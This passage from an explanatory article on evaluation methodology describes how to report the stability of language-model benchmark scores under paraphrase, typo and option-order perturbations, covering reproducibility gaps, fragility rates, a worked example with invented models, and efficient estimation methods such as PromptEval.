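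Qin and Tong vary the scoring rules and keep the models' outputs fixed. If their idea is extended to changes of input, the family F becomes the set of question versions, and D has to include each model's answers to every version. Those answers vary from run to run, so noise alone can produce a second ranking. One safeguard is to report a swap between two models only if each leads the other on some version by more than chance would explain.

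### Claims that nobody can reconstruct

Other researchers need the evidence behind a published claim to recalculate it. Qin and Tong looked for this evidence in one fixed snapshot of Inspect Evals, a public collection of evaluations created by AISI and two other organizations. They could not find enough evidence to reconstruct a past claim for 110 of the 124 eligible evaluations.

Qin and Tong recorded the first thing missing in each case. In the main group of 103 failures, 47 had source material or results that they could not reliably link, 35 lacked the compared systems' answers on a common set of items, and nine lacked a judge model's decisions. One benchmark of 11,698 questions about images offers its whole 25.5 GB dataset for download, but not the much smaller files of models' answers. In another, a model's run ended after 42 of 78 tasks, and there was no rule for how to count the rest.

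Missing evidence doesn't make a benchmark faulty, and Qin and Tong searched only the public material linked to each evaluation. Running the evaluation again would not recover the missing evidence. It would test a new claim, because a new run produces new answers and often uses newer models and judges.

### What a stability report should contain

There is no standard format for these reports. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a request for comments on draft guidance, describes consistent evaluation practices as only beginning to emerge. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), a guide from a group of nine countries and the European Union, covers many of the details that testers should record, although it leaves the interpretation of results out of scope. A stability report should include:

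- The claims, each specific enough for the results to contradict it.
- The declared family and its admission rule, with the date when the testers fixed them. Otherwise, readers can't tell whether the testers kept only the changes that gave the result they wanted.
- The share of changed items found valid, how many items the reviewers checked, and whether the reviewers were people or models. Faulty items can produce a drop by themselves.
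- The number of runs per item, the model version and its settings. The network's guide also asks for the provider, because companies that serve the same model can run it in ways that affect its abilities.
- The scorer, and the scores from a second scorer. In a separate test by Qin and Tong, replacing one rule that treated the two sides of a comparison differently moved an estimated effect from about −40 points to zero, with the same predictions.
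- Clean and perturbed scores, with an interval for the difference that uses the pairing of items.
- The flip rate and the rate between repeated runs of the original. Only the excess is evidence of an effect.
- The worst result and the number of versions tried.
- Changes in the ranking, listed by pair of models, since a high rank correlation can hide a swap at the top.
- Results on a fresh test set, with and without the same changes, if the report claims that a model has overfitted.
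- The full outputs, or a date when the testers will release them.

A simple way to get the paired interval is the bootstrap that *Robust Explanations for User Trust in Enterprise NLP Systems* (2026) uses to measure the stability of explanations. The testers draw items at random with replacement, keeping each original together with its changed version, and recalculate the result. They repeat this 10,000 times, and the middle 95% of the results form the interval.

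Accuracy drops and label flips need separate entries because one does not determine the other. *Evaluating LLM Robustness Under Domain-Specific Prompt Perturbations in Public Health Applications* (2026) counts a flip whenever a model's chosen label changes, even from one wrong label to another. By this count, Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4.1 nano both had a flip rate of about 19.5%, but accuracy fell by 6 points for Qwen2.5-7B and 8 points for GPT-4.1 nano.

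*LIBERO-MOR* (2026), a robustness benchmark for models that control robots, recommends reporting the clean and perturbed success rates first, then a normalized measure, then the results for each kind of change, and then the results at each level of severity. A normalized measure can mislead if it is reported alone. A model that falls from 90% to 72% and one that falls from 50% to 40% both keep 80% of their original score, but the first is still far more accurate.

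### An example report

Model M and its competitor, model N, in this table are invented. M scores 90% on a public benchmark and 84% when the input is perturbed. On a fresh test set, it scores 85% and 82%, respectively. Each perturbed score is an average over three kinds of change.

| Entry | Result |
|---|---|
| Claims | M scores above 75% on the public items with every tested change. M ranks above N. M's public score is higher than its score on new items. |
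| Family, fixed before the test | One paraphrase; typos in one word in 20; options in random order |
| Admission rule | Every reasonable reading leads to the original answer, and all numbers stay intact |
| Validity check | Three people solved 200 changed items without seeing the originals and found 194 valid (97%) |
| Items and runs | 1,000 public and 1,000 fresh items; four runs of each version at temperature 1 |
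| Scorer | Text patterns; a second, model-based scorer gives 90% and 85% on the public items |
| Public items | 90% clean, 84% perturbed; drop of 6 points (95% interval 4.4 to 7.6) |
| Fresh items | 85% clean, 82% perturbed; drop of 3 points (1.4 to 4.6) |
| Flips, public items | 14% between original and changed items; 8% between two runs of the original |
| Results by change, public items | Paraphrase 86%, option order 85%, typos 81% (worst of three) |
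| M against N, public items | Original 90–87, paraphrase 86–85, option order 85–84, typos 81–84 |
| Clean public score minus clean fresh score | 5 points (2.6 to 7.4) |

The first claim holds, since M's lowest score is 81%. The second depends on the version, because N leads when the questions contain typos. The third is well supported if the fresh items are as hard as the public ones, which the testers would have to show separately.

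The four-score comparison divides the 6-point drop into 3 points of fragility and 3 points of advantage tied to the original wording, but some of the fragility may not be real. If a faulty change halves the model's chance of matching the answer key, the 3% of items that are faulty would lower the score by a little over 1 point. The second scorer's results suggest that misread answers lower it by another point. If both errors affect the fresh items equally, M's true fragility could be closer to 1 point than 3. Readers can work this out only because the report includes the validity check and the second scorer's results.

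### Reporting a comparison between models

An average score can put one model ahead of another even if its lead comes from a few tasks. Oh (2026), in *Position*, a paper subtitled "State-of-the-Art Claims Require State-of-the-Art Evidence", measures how often this kind of problem affects leaderboards. For each pair of models, Oh applies three tests to the one with the better average:

- Win rate: does it win on more than 60% of the tasks?
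- Effect size: is its average lead more than 0.2 times the standard deviation of its lead across tasks?
- Breakdown point: would someone have to remove more than 20% of the tasks to reverse the order?

The fragility rate is the share of pairs in which the leading model fails at least one test. Oh calculated this rate for up to 20 top models on each of ten leaderboards. The rate was 39% for MMLU, 44% for LiveBench (a general benchmark for language models) and 75% for one measure of time-series forecasting. Across all 1,702 pairs, it was about 52%.

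Oh also states that the rate stays above 50% on all ten leaderboards even with more lenient thresholds, but in the paper's own results, four of the ten are below 50% at the standard thresholds. The evidence of fragility is therefore weaker for the two language model leaderboards than for the ten as a whole. Even so, on MMLU the rate was highest among the top ten models, where people are most likely to claim that one is the best. The average scores of the top two models differed by only 0.07 points.

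A high fragility rate does not show that a leaderboard is wrong. A model that is much better than another at coding but slightly worse at everything else could have the higher average and still fail the win-rate test, and that failure may only reflect where the model is strong. *The Flaw of Averages* (Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi, 2025) proposes a related measure of how evenly a single model performs across a benchmark's subject areas.

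Oh's tests compare tasks, but testers could apply them to versions of the same questions. In the example report, M leads N on three of four versions, so it passes the win-rate test. Its leads of 3, 1, 1 and −3 points average 0.5, with a standard deviation of 2.5, so its effect size is just under 0.2 and it fails the effect-size test. The breakdown test is uninformative here, because removing even one of the four versions removes 25% of them. Testers who want to use it need a larger family of versions.

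Oh recommends matching the wording of a claim to the evidence. "Ranks first on this benchmark" is a weaker claim than "state of the art", and adding the win rate and effect size shows how consistent and how large the lead is. For M, an accurate sentence would be "M scores higher than N on the original questions and lower on the same questions with typos".

### Keeping the cost down

The example report requires 32,000 answers from M (2,000 items, four versions and four runs), compared with 1,000 for an ordinary score on the public benchmark. A larger family would require more answers, but testers can estimate many of the results from a sample.

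#### Estimating scores for many templates

*Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs* (Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced PromptEval, which estimates the spread of scores over many prompt templates without asking every question with every template. MMLU has about 14,000 questions, so asking all of them with 100 templates would take about 1.4 million answers. PromptEval estimated the spread over the 100 templates from about as many answers as two ordinary runs of the benchmark.

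It works because results for one template carry information about the others. If a question is hard with the first ten templates, it will probably be hard with the eleventh. The simplest version gives each template i a strength θ_i and each question j a difficulty β_j, and sets the chance of a correct answer to

σ(θ_i − β_j), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

For a question with difficulty −1, a template with strength 1 gives a chance of σ(2), or 88%, and one with strength 0 gives σ(1), or 73%. The testers proceed as follows:

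1. Choose a small sample of template-question pairs in which every template and every question appears about equally often.
2. Collect the model's answers and fit the strengths and difficulties to them.
3. Use the formula to predict the results for the pairs they did not test.
4. Combine the real and predicted results into a score for each template.

More elaborate versions also use the text of the templates, so that similar templates get similar strengths.

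The testers can then report quantiles of the scores. Maia Polo and colleagues interpret the median as typical performance, the 5% quantile as what a user unfamiliar with prompting might get, and the 95% quantile as what an expert might achieve. Testers can estimate the median from few answers but need more to estimate the extreme quantiles.

PromptEval's simple formula assumes that a better template helps with every question. It can't represent the effect Zhang and colleagues found, where added text raises accuracy on some questions and lowers it on others. PromptEval is therefore better for estimating scores than for finding the questions that flip.

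Maia Polo and colleagues also ran all 100 templates on 15 open models. Llama 3 70B Instruct had the best MMLU score with every template, so the claim about the overall winner was stable. Claims about individual subjects were much less stable, because most models' scores within a single subject varied by about 10 points on average.

#### Evaluation as inference

Jo and Wilson treat a benchmark score as evidence about a model's ability. They define accuracy on an item as the average over all natural phrasings of it, so they estimate it from several phrasings.

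Jo and Wilson measure the uncertainty with a clustered bootstrap, which draws items at random and keeps all the wordings of each item together. Treating ten wordings of each item as independent questions could make the standard error too small by a factor of up to √10, or about 3.

Item response theory, a method from educational testing, can reduce the number of questions needed. It models the probability of a correct answer as σ(a_iθ − b_i), where θ is the model's ability, b_i is the question's difficulty and a_i is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. After each answer, the software updates its estimate of θ and picks a question that should improve the estimate. A question that the model is almost certain to get right or wrong would improve it little.

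The method estimates a model's ability, which differs from accuracy because it takes the difficulty of the questions into account. One Qwen model had the same accuracy on two tasks but a lower ability on the task with easier questions. A report should therefore label each score as ability or accuracy. The method also needs the difficulty of each question in advance, usually from other models' results. Generated paraphrases only approximate how people would phrase a question.

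#### Testing fewer items

Testers can also run the whole family on a random subset of the items. *Stress-Testing Efficient Responsible-AI Evaluation* (2026) describes a useful check on this shortcut. The researchers cut a benchmark to half its size or less in five ways chosen in advance, to see whether their conclusions depended on which items they kept. They report the size and direction of each change instead of a single pass or fail.

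Mixed-effects models, which Długosz and colleagues used on GSM-Symbolic, can also help. NIST tested 22 frontier language models on three benchmarks and found that this kind of analysis measured uncertainty more efficiently than methods without regression.

### Objections to declared families

#### Developers can train on the declared changes

Once testers publish a family of input changes, developers can prepare their models for it. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) describes models that were trained and combined to work well with many prompt templates. In one comparison, using all the templates instead of only the first two raised the score with the worst prompt from 38% to 45%, while the score with the best prompt stayed at about 63.5%.

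A gain in measured stability is a real improvement if it carries over to prompts that users write themselves, but it is misleading if the model has only learned the templates in the test. Testers can check by leaving one kind of change out of the published family and measuring whether the model has improved on that too.

Researchers can also publish the rule for making the changes and withhold the items it generates. A developer can then train a model to cope with typos, but not on the particular typos in the test. This works only if the rule can produce many different items. For example, four answer options have just 24 possible orders, so a developer could train on all of them.

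Withholding items makes a result harder for others to check, which is the problem Qin and Tong found in Inspect Evals. Testers can reduce it by publishing a cryptographic hash of the test file, a short code that would change if anyone edited the file. When they retire the test and release the items, readers can use the hash to confirm that these are the items the testers used.

#### There is no natural way to weight the changes

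M's perturbed score of 84% gives paraphrases, option order and typos equal weight, but no rule requires equal weights. If typos made up 70% of the changes that a service's users introduce and the other two made up 15% each, weighting by those shares would give a score of 82%. *LIBERO-MOR* also uses equal weights, because they are easy to understand and reproduce, but notes that a robot with frequent communication delays would call for different weights.

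Publishing the result for each change lets readers apply their own weights and shows which conclusions do not depend on the weights. M's average over the changed versions is between 81% and 86% whatever the weights. M leads N by 1 point with paraphrases and with reordered options but trails by 3 with typos, so M has the higher average only if typos get less than a quarter of the weight. Readers may be able to tell whether typos should get less than a quarter of the weight for their own users, even if they don't know the exact figure.

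#### The worst case gets worse as the family grows

Adding a version to a family can never raise the worst score or remove an answer from an identified set, so a tester who wants a claim to fail can keep adding versions until it does. Qin and Tong show the effect of adding alternatives on BEIR, a benchmark for search systems. With five ways of measuring the results, the same system always won and two of three pairs of systems kept their order, but with 25, the winner varied and no pair kept its order.

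Fixing the family in advance prevents this. Disputed changes can go in a separate review family, where they don't determine the main result. A wider family can still leave most orderings unchanged. In Qin and Tong's three detailed case studies, 13 of the 15 pairs that kept their order in the primary family also kept it in the review family.

A low quantile is often more useful than the minimum. If testers generate templates by a fixed rule, the 5% quantile stabilizes as they add more, while the minimum can keep falling. The minimum still matters when one bad failure would be serious, and the International Network recommends worst-case statistics for assessing risk. Testers who report the minimum should rerun the worst version and report the new score, because the first one was probably low partly by chance.
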